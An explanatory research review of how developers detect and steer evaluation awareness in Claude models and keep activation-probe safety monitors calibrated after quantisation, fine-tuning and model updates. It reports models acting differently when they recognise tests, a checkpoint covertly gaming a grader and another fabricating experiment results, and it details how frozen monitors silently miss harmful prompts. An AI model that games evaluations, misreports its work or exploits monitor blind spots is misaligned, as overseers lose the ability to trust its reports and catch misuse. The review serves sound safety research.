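Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer partway through post-training and checked that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. The company then used model diffing to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model.

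On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten features with the largest increases in activity were related to unreal content. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios. On the set about blackmail, the top two were features for machine-generated text and for AI safety discussions. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents. For one set, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the rise on that set.

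The same comparison also gave some evidence of real improvement, because features for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active. However, the scenarios in that prompt-only set closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the rise might be smaller on unfamiliar tests.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness in the model's outputs by exaggerating the difference between two models:

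$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{amplified}}=\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ contains the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. If the score for the word "test" is 1 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 in Sonnet 4.5, setting $\alpha=1$ raises it to 3. The amplified model identified scenarios as tests more often, including one that Sonnet 4.5 had not identified as a test.

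### Behaviour with the features suppressed

A feature can become more active during training without affecting behaviour, as the experiments on small models showed. In Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed over post-training and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested effects on behaviour directly by suppressing 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

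| Test | Unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but for most directions the rate of misaligned actions was 5% or lower. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering. With 100 prompts, 9% and 11% are too close to tell apart, so this test alone can't show that Sonnet 4.5 stays safer than Sonnet 4 once its awareness of being tested is suppressed. The research sabotage test gives a clearer comparison, because Sonnet 4's rate on it was over 40%.

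An earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising a test. In longer simulated conversations, most of the additional misconduct was going along with harmful instructions. Anthropic did not find the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

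The effect appears to be weaker in some later Claude models. Tim Hua, who also researches this kind of steering, notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that suppression made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but barely changed its rate of misalignment. Anthropic had stopped training on tempting scenarios for that model. Hua's tentative explanation is that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

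For a version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour. These findings may not apply to other developers' models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety differed between models.

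### Was awareness of the test the cause?

Steering can cause general damage to a model, and a damaged model might misbehave no matter which concept the developer suppressed. To check this, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that general damage does not explain the feature results. The evidence is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not match their strength to that of the random features.

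Comparison with random features cannot rule out a more specific side effect. Suppose one entry of the activation represents "this is a test" and another represents "this is unethical", and the extracted direction is (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting two units of it lowers both entries by about 1.4. Misconduct may then rise because the model has lost some ethical caution, even if awareness of the test had no effect. Anthropic considers such mixing of concepts unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, since the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot exclude it. The "fake or suspicious content" feature is a plausible case, because it also promotes the word "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less alert to fraud within the scenario.

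The risk is greater for one of the three directions used on Mythos Preview. Anthropic derived it from the contrast between agents that behave differently when observed and agents that do not, so the direction probably represents a kind of misconduct as well as awareness of an observer.

A direction can also encode friendliness. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* examines a direction that separates automated from human grading. This direction combines at least two contrasts, one between machine and human graders and one between correctness and quality as the standard. When the overlap between the two contrasts is removed, each still has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the original direction. Steering towards the human side favours words such as "warmly" and "thoughtful", and the post reports broader changes in personality. A safety score that improves under this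 steering might therefore reflect a warmer manner rather than a belief about the grader.

A stronger control would steer separately with directions for friendliness, suspicion and ethical caution, at matched strengths, and compare the effects with those of the test direction. It would also test several strengths, because the effect of steering can reverse as strength changes. In one Mythos Preview scenario, the model was searching for credentials it had no permission to use. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also made it search less, because it refused more often. In some other scenarios, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it.

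*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that the model may also detect the steering itself and behave differently as a result. A fall in verbalised awareness does not prove that the model has stopped recognising tests. A reply to Hua argues that steering might only make the model less likely to say so. Hua expects spoken and unspoken awareness to fall together, especially when the steering direction comes from paired prompts rather than from examples of the model mentioning tests.

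Steering can be checked on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. This shows that steering can reveal hidden behaviour in at least one case, although a coding habit is simpler than a disposition to deceive.

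The direction also needs testing. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that an evaluation-awareness direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99 when the wording resembled the examples used to find it. On new wordings with matched formats, the AUROC fell to about 0.81, while random directions and simple cues such as prompt length reached about 0.64. The direction therefore carried some information about evaluation, but much of its apparent accuracy came from prompt format.

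### Decoding what the model leaves unsaid

Anthropic has also used an *activation verbaliser*, a network that converts an activation into a short description in ordinary language, on its 2026 models. For Mythos Preview, it applied the verbaliser to the last token before each of the model's turns in simulated conversations, after removing those that openly mentioned evaluation. A language model then judged whether the descriptions showed evaluation awareness. Counting both spoken and unspoken signs, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Alignment scores were not obviously different in the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness.

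Only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work at Anthropic showed unspoken awareness of being evaluated. If all seven were errors, the false positive rate for ordinary coding would be about 0.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in the dramatic situations used for safety tests. It gives no false negative rate, and a separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the decoded descriptions. The 7.6% figure is therefore a rough measurement, and its accuracy is unknown.

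The decoded descriptions can suggest other problems that don't appear in the visible text. In one case, an early checkpoint of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and found that two rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but the decoded text included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final answer gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

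Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar case of fabrication. An early checkpoint wrote that one game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The decoded text described the passage as an invented experiment. A behavioural check could also have exposed the false claim, but the decoded text suggests that the model was not simply mistaken.

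The same analysis suggests that recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In some cases, the decoded text suggested that the model recognised it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, but it still complied. A bad score can therefore also misrepresent how a model would behave in real use.

For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked mainly at conversations that its behavioural monitors had already flagged, so the examples do not show how common these problems are. Anthropic also does not report false positive or false negative rates for the decoded descriptions, so they are useful leads for an investigator but weak evidence that a model is safe. They could also become less useful as a check if developers trained models to produce reassuring readings.

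### What developers can log during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning encourages a model to represent its grader because the grader determines the reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, which is another sign that such steering affects style.

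Routine logs are simpler and mostly aim to detect failed training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends the following readings besides reward and loss, based largely on runs with models of up to 30 billion parameters:

| Reading | Warning sign | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | Falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Answers becoming nearly identical |
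| Spread of rewards across answers to one problem | Falls to zero | Nothing to learn from, because all answers score the same |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Spikes, or exceeds about 0.5 | Reward hacking or instability |
| Size of the gradient (the signal for changing the weights) | Spikes | Training about to break down |
| Share of badly formatted outputs | Rises | Loss of a trained format, such as tool calls |
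| KL divergence on fixed neutral text | Rises | Change outside the training task |
| Residual stream drift, by layer | Changes size or direction | Internal change that the reward does not reflect |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, entropy is about 0.33, and for 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.06. Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and says such signals typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. Verma presents the thresholds as starting points and does not give their false positive or false negative rates.

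Only the last reading in the table is an internal measure, and none of the readings identifies harmful intent. Verma relies on a quality test that is not part of the reward to detect reward hacking. If the reward rises while the test score falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward. Verma had no automatic alarm for this pattern.

The full set of internal probes added about 9% overhead to a run. Verma used them to compare two runs of a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks. One run froze the component that chooses the subnetworks and reached a validation accuracy of 0.555. The other added noise to that component and reached 0.650. Residual stream drift was negative in the first run and initially positive in the second, so Verma proposes that the direction of drift predicts ability better than its size does. But drift in the second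 run also turned negative, falling from +0.059 at step 100 to −0.086 at step 125. Verma interprets this as the model settling into a new and better state, but a developer watching the run live could not have inferred this from the drift alone.

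## Does a monitor still work after the model is updated?

After building a monitor for a model, developers usually compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a customer or replace it with a newer release. A *frozen monitor* is a probe and threshold that developers fit on one version of a model and keep unchanged for later versions. Developers then don't have to collect new labelled examples and refit the probe, but the old probe may misclassify the new activations. For example, the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues needed recalibration for one larger Qwen model. The monitors in this section have a simpler task, which for most of them is flagging harmful prompts.

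### How a probe goes stale

A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. Suppose a model's mean activation is (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (2, 0) for harmful ones, and the probe has $\mathbf{w}=(1,0)$ and an offset $b$ of 0. The average scores are 0 and 2. Suppose fine-tuning then rotates every activation by 60 degrees. The harmful mean moves to (1, 1.73), which is still 2 away from the harmless mean, but the old probe gives it a score of only 1. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

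The model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt as well as before, and a new probe with $\mathbf{w}=(0.5,0.87)$ would recover the whole difference. In general, if the direction separating the prompts turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, which is half at 60 degrees and 87% at 30 degrees.

### Which updates do the damage

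*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained four kinds of probe on the last token of the prompt. One detected harmful requests, one high-stakes situations, and one personal information such as names and addresses. The fourth, the refusal probe, separated prompts that a model should refuse from harmless ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model actually refused.

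Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates. Five were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one on general instructions, one on safety data and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA additions merged into the original weights. The last was *QLoRA*, which trains LoRA additions on top of a quantised model.

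| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The large difference between quantisation and fine-tuning makes sense, because quantisation methods aim to keep a model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is harder to interpret because Duan ran QLoRA only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three datasets. Some of the gap may therefore come from the data.

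The 2,520 cases are also far from independent. They come from 84 combinations of model, probe and update, each measured at six layers with five probes trained on different subsamples. Merging LoRA into the weights hardly changes the computation, so LoRA and merged LoRA failed in almost the same cases. The percentages describe this grid well, but a developer who monitors one carefully chosen layer could face a rather different risk.

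The property a probe detects mattered about as much as the type of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that fine-tuning easily displaces. Fine-tuning the model to remove personal information also changed how it handles the text that this probe reads. But the refusal probe stayed fairly stable after safety training, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the related probe.

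Duan could partly predict the failures from the type of update, the layer and the probe's behaviour on the original model. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, checking those with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler method did. The advantage over the simpler method was smallest when Duan trained the predictor on one model and applied it to the other, so the predictions are more useful for deciding which monitors to check first than for deciding which to skip.

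### A moved direction can still be readable

A probe can still work after a change in direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 helped produce.

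The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC of the unchanged probes moved by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the distilled models, based on the size of the turn, the old probe should have kept 82–86% of the separation available to a new one, but it kept 88–98%, probably because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so did not affect its output. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts under distillation. A developer who measured only the angle might therefore discard a monitor that still worked.

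These probes used XSTest, the same prompts as Duan's refusal probe, so the two results are compatible. They don't show how well a probe for personal information would survive distillation. Tsatsos also could not test reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints differed so little from their base models. The cosine similarity between each checkpoint's activations and its base model's was at least 0.9998.

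### Retraining and realignment

The most direct fix is to retrain the probe on activations from the updated model. In 42 cases that Duan examined, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had mostly moved the information without destroying it. However, retraining requires someone to collect or keep labelled examples for each property.

*Realignment* avoids the labels by translating the new activations back into the old coordinates. A developer passes the same prompts through both versions of the model and records the old activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ and the new activation $\mathbf{h}'_i$ for each prompt $i$. The next step is to fit a matrix $A$ that turns new activations into old ones. One common method is ridge regression:

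$$\hat{A}=\arg\min_A\ \sum_i\lVert A\mathbf{h}'_i-\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large entries in $A$, which helps when there are few prompts relative to the number of activation dimensions. The frozen probe's score is then $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\hat{A}\mathbf{h}')+b$. In the two-dimensional example, the ideal $A$ rotates activations back by 60 degrees. The harmful mean returns from (1, 1.73) to (2, 0), and the probe gives it a score of 2 again. The prompts do not need labels, but the developer must have the old model or its stored activations.

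Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had lost too little AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, and one that had fallen to 0.65 would pass at 0.71.

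Typical repairs were much better than the standard required. Probes for personal information had an AUROC of 0.855 on the original model and 0.853–0.861 after the best label-free repair. For harmful requests, the figures were 0.951 and 0.954–0.958. The probes got worse when Duan mismatched the pairs of activations or used a random rotation instead, so the improvement depends on matching the two versions of the model.

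A different approach is to build the probe on measurements that a rotation cannot change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

$$s(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}_j)=\arccos\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert}$$

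If fine-tuning rotates all activations in the same way, the angles between them stay the same. A developer can therefore train a probe on the angles between each activation and those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model once, without labels, and keeps the probe. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers before computing the angles. When they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data, these probes lost less accuracy than ordinary ones.

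Anchors can even allow a probe to work on a separately trained model, though not reliably. Probes that predict whether a model will answer a mathematics problem correctly had an average AUROC of 0.78 when transferred among four models, but only 0.52 when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79, so the information was present in a form that the transferred probe could not detect.

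### The same ranking, the wrong threshold

All of these results use AUROC, which measures only ranking. An update can leave the ranking unchanged and still ruin the threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Suppose also that harmful prompts have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation, so the monitor flags 75% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, each harmful prompt is still above or below each harmless one exactly as before, and AUROC cannot change. But any harmless prompt that used to score above 1.03 is now over the threshold, and about 15% of harmless prompts did. Subtracting 1.3 causes the opposite problem:

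| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |

For a service with a million harmless requests a day, the first change would increase daily false alarms from 10,000 to 150,000. After the second, the monitor would raise unusually few alarms and miss about three quarters of harmful requests.

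For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false positive rate at threshold $T$ is

$$\text{FPR}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread therefore matters as well as the mean. If $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 1.5 while the mean stays at 0, the same threshold flags 6% of harmless prompts. Strict thresholds are especially sensitive because they sit in the thin tail of the distribution. With a threshold of 1.64, which normally flags 5%, adding 1.3 raises the rate to 37%. That is about a sevenfold increase, compared with fifteenfold at the stricter threshold.

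### False alarms after public model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found this kind of failure in updates that developers had released. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, using open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They chose each probe's layer using only the older model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 cases.

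The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. The table shows a selection of cases and gives the change in false positives as an average ratio over many random splits of the data.

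| Update | False positives multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
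| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training stage | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the ten cases with more false alarms, the monitors also caught more harmful prompts, as expected if their scores had simply shifted upward. The last row shows the more dangerous failure, in which detection halved while users would have seen fewer false alarms and AUROC barely changed. One case doesn't show how common such failures are.

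The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first half of the study, compared with two of nine in the second half. The first half consisted mostly of updates from base to instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later updates are safer for a monitor. However, Shire and Kim also changed how they presented prompts between the two halves, so they cannot attribute the difference to the type of update. A looser threshold, with a target of 5%, reduced the number of failures, but the false positive rate still doubled in five cases and halved in one.

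After the same base-to-instruction update, the Mistral probe also flagged more safe prompts that merely sound dangerous. Shire and Kim applied it at a middle layer to the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and the share it flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

In Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes, safety training raised the probe's false positive rate further above its target than general training did. After 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with a safety dataset and 1.6 times with general instructions. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. They ran each fine-tune only once and on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

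AUROC fell less in these fine-tunes than in earlier ones, by a median of about 0.009 compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cases. According to Shire and Kim, the ordinary probes that Bakker and Louizos tested on XSTest lost an average of 0.051 to 0.097 under LoRA. The studies differ in models, prompts, training data and tokens used, and nobody has separated their effects. A small fall in AUROC in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will still rank inputs as well after an update in another.

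### Resetting the threshold

If an update mostly shifts the scores, the simplest repair is to move the threshold by the same amount, which requires no change to the probe and no new labels. The developer uses the updated model to rescore the harmless prompts that were originally used to set the threshold, then chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the example with a shift of +1.3, the threshold would move from 2.33 to 3.63, and the monitor would again flag 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

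Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cases in the first half of their study, using 1,000 stored prompts. The false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine. The detection rate did not always return to its earlier level. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, the monitor flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

The stored prompts also help show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim compared the mean and spread of the prompts' scores before and after an update and used the normal formula to estimate the change in false positives. Across the 156 combinations of case and layer in the first half, this check flagged 91.8% of those in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 1.9% of these failures. Counting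 how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold did about as well as the formula, catching 93.6% of the failures and clearing 88.6% of the rest.

Changes in the mean and spread also explain most of the failures. In the second half of the study, predictions based on both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73.0% for predictions based only on the shift in the mean. Many of those cases had barely changed and were easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, predictions were that close in 77% of cases using both and 41% using only the mean.

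A reset works only if the stored prompts resemble the requests that the monitor will receive. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On the same base models, without any update, those thresholds caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts from another collection.

Repairing a probe with live traffic instead of stored prompts can make it less accurate. Many probes standardise each entry of an activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so another plausible repair is to recompute these values from live traffic after the update. Shire and Kim found that recomputing them worked reasonably well when half of the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's original training data. With 1% harmful prompts, as in their simulated traffic, the false positive rate rose to between 4.7 and 24 times its target, and in eight of nine cases the result was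 worse than no repair. This is probably because the probe was trained on data whose average activation lay between the harmful and harmless classes. When nearly all the prompts are harmless, the new average lies in the harmless class, so ordinary prompts get scores that previously indicated a borderline case.

### Why realignment passes one test and fails the other

Realignment did not reliably restore the threshold in Shire and Kim's experiment, although it looked like a complete solution in Duan's. Shire and Kim tried two versions on 27 updates: the nine first-half cases, the nine second-half updates and nine LoRA fine-tunes. Ridge regression left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. Procrustes, which allows $A$ only to rotate or reflect the activations, missed the target in 13.

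Both versions kept AUROC acceptable every time. This test was easy to pass because the frozen probes had not lost enough AUROC to count as stale. Shire and Kim therefore had to adapt Duan's criterion to require only that realignment did not make a probe stale. Their result doesn't contradict the 111 successful repairs, which fixed probes whose ranking had deteriorated. It shows that restoring the ranking and restoring the false positive rate are separate problems.

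A realigned activation approximates the old one, and a small systematic error can have a large effect in the tail of the score distribution. Suppose realignment restores the mean harmless score to 0 but leaves the standard deviation at 0.85 instead of 1. The threshold of 2.33 is now 2.74 standard deviations from the mean, so the monitor flags 0.3% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. If the harmful scores shrink in the same proportion, the monitor still ranks prompts as well as it did originally. Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions in this way, although Shire and Kim got mixed results when they tested shrinkage as the explanation. A developer can use realignment to recover a lost ranking, but should then measure the false positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

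### A working probe on a model that no longer refuses

Even a probe with the right ranking and threshold may be a poor predictor of the model's behaviour. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to give a plan after 200 training steps on ordinary instructions. A version given the same amount of training on school mathematics still refused.

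Cao and colleagues froze their probes and read them at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at that last template token.

When applied at the end of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, including a Ministral model that now complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A developer who looked only at this probe would see that it still worked well, but would miss that the model had almost stopped refusing. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models showed a smaller gap between how well probes detected harmful prompts and how often the models refused them.

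The readings at the end of the template did change. Cao and colleagues measured the probe's separation as the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, divided by their spread. In versions where compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points, the median separation was 38% of the original model's, compared with 87% in the other versions. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions.

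Three requests to the fine-tuned Llama model show that this reading is only a tendency. On this scale, 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful requests.

| Request | End of request | End of template | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complied |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refused |
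| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Refused, with a warning |

The harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while the harmless ones stayed in place, so a check that uses only harmless prompts would miss this change. At the original threshold, the probe at the end of the template missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal, but it flagged no harmless requests in any version. A developer should therefore also store some labelled harmful prompts and use them to measure detection after each update.

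Cao and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether refusal returned, so the drift may accompany weaker refusal without causing it. The probes' nearly perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on where the prompts came from. On requests from other collections, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.83–0.96 even before fine-tuning, and they lost some separation afterwards.

To predict what a model will do, a developer can train a probe on labels for the model's responses instead of labels for the requests. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe of each kind on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was asked for a graphic description of domestic violence, the request probe's score was 0.998 and the response probe's was 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the model refused it.

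The response probe uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 on harmful requests alone, where recognising harm doesn't help. On three other model families, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Other language models labelled the answers, and each probe was fitted and tested on the same model. After an update, the response probe would probably need refitting sooner than a request probe, because Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes activations most at the end of the prompt.

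## Can adding an unwanted direction during fine-tuning stop the trait from being learned?

Adding an unwanted concept direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning can greatly reduce how much of the trait the model learns, though often not to zero. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method, called *preventative steering*, in 2025. It is counterintuitive because adding an "evil" direction to a finished model makes its answers more malicious. The idea is that if the added direction already supplies the trait during training, the weights will change less to produce it. When the developer then removes the direction, the trait should go with it. Monitors use the same kind of direction, but they can only warn that training has gone wrong.

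### The procedure

The most detailed analysis comes from Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, who worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute an evil direction $\mathbf{v}$ as a difference of means, using the original model's answers to the same questions under an evil instruction and a neutral one.
2. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data with LoRA, adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation of every token at one layer (layer 20 of 28).
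3. After training, stop adding $\mathbf{v}$ and keep the new weights.

During training, the activation at the chosen layer $\ell$ therefore becomes

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \epsilon\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the steering strength. Grant and colleagues did not rescale $\mathbf{v}$ to length 1, so their main setting, $\epsilon=2$, adds twice the average difference between evil and neutral answers.

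### A toy account

A toy model with a single number shows why this might work. Let $c$ be the model's own component along the trait direction, starting at 0, and let $s$ be the amount of steering. Suppose the training data fit best when the total, $c+s$, is 2. Training then pushes $c$ by an amount proportional to $2-(c+s)$:

| Steering $s$ | First push on $c$ | Where $c$ settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2 |
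| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows how much of the trait remains after the developer removes the steering. With no steering, the model learns the whole trait. Steering of 2 supplies as much of the trait as the training data contain, so the model has none left to learn. Steering of 3 supplies more than the data contain, so training compensates by moving the model away from the trait.

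The same arithmetic suggests that steering could remove a trait the model already has. If $c$ starts at 2 and the steering is 2, the first push is −2, which returns $c$ to 0.

A real network can express a trait through many components at many layers, so the toy model can't predict how well steering will work.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* does something similar with words. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when using the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

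The method also worked against emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code, reward hacking or odd aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For insecure code, a control prompt with similar wording but no mention of flawed code did not help, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

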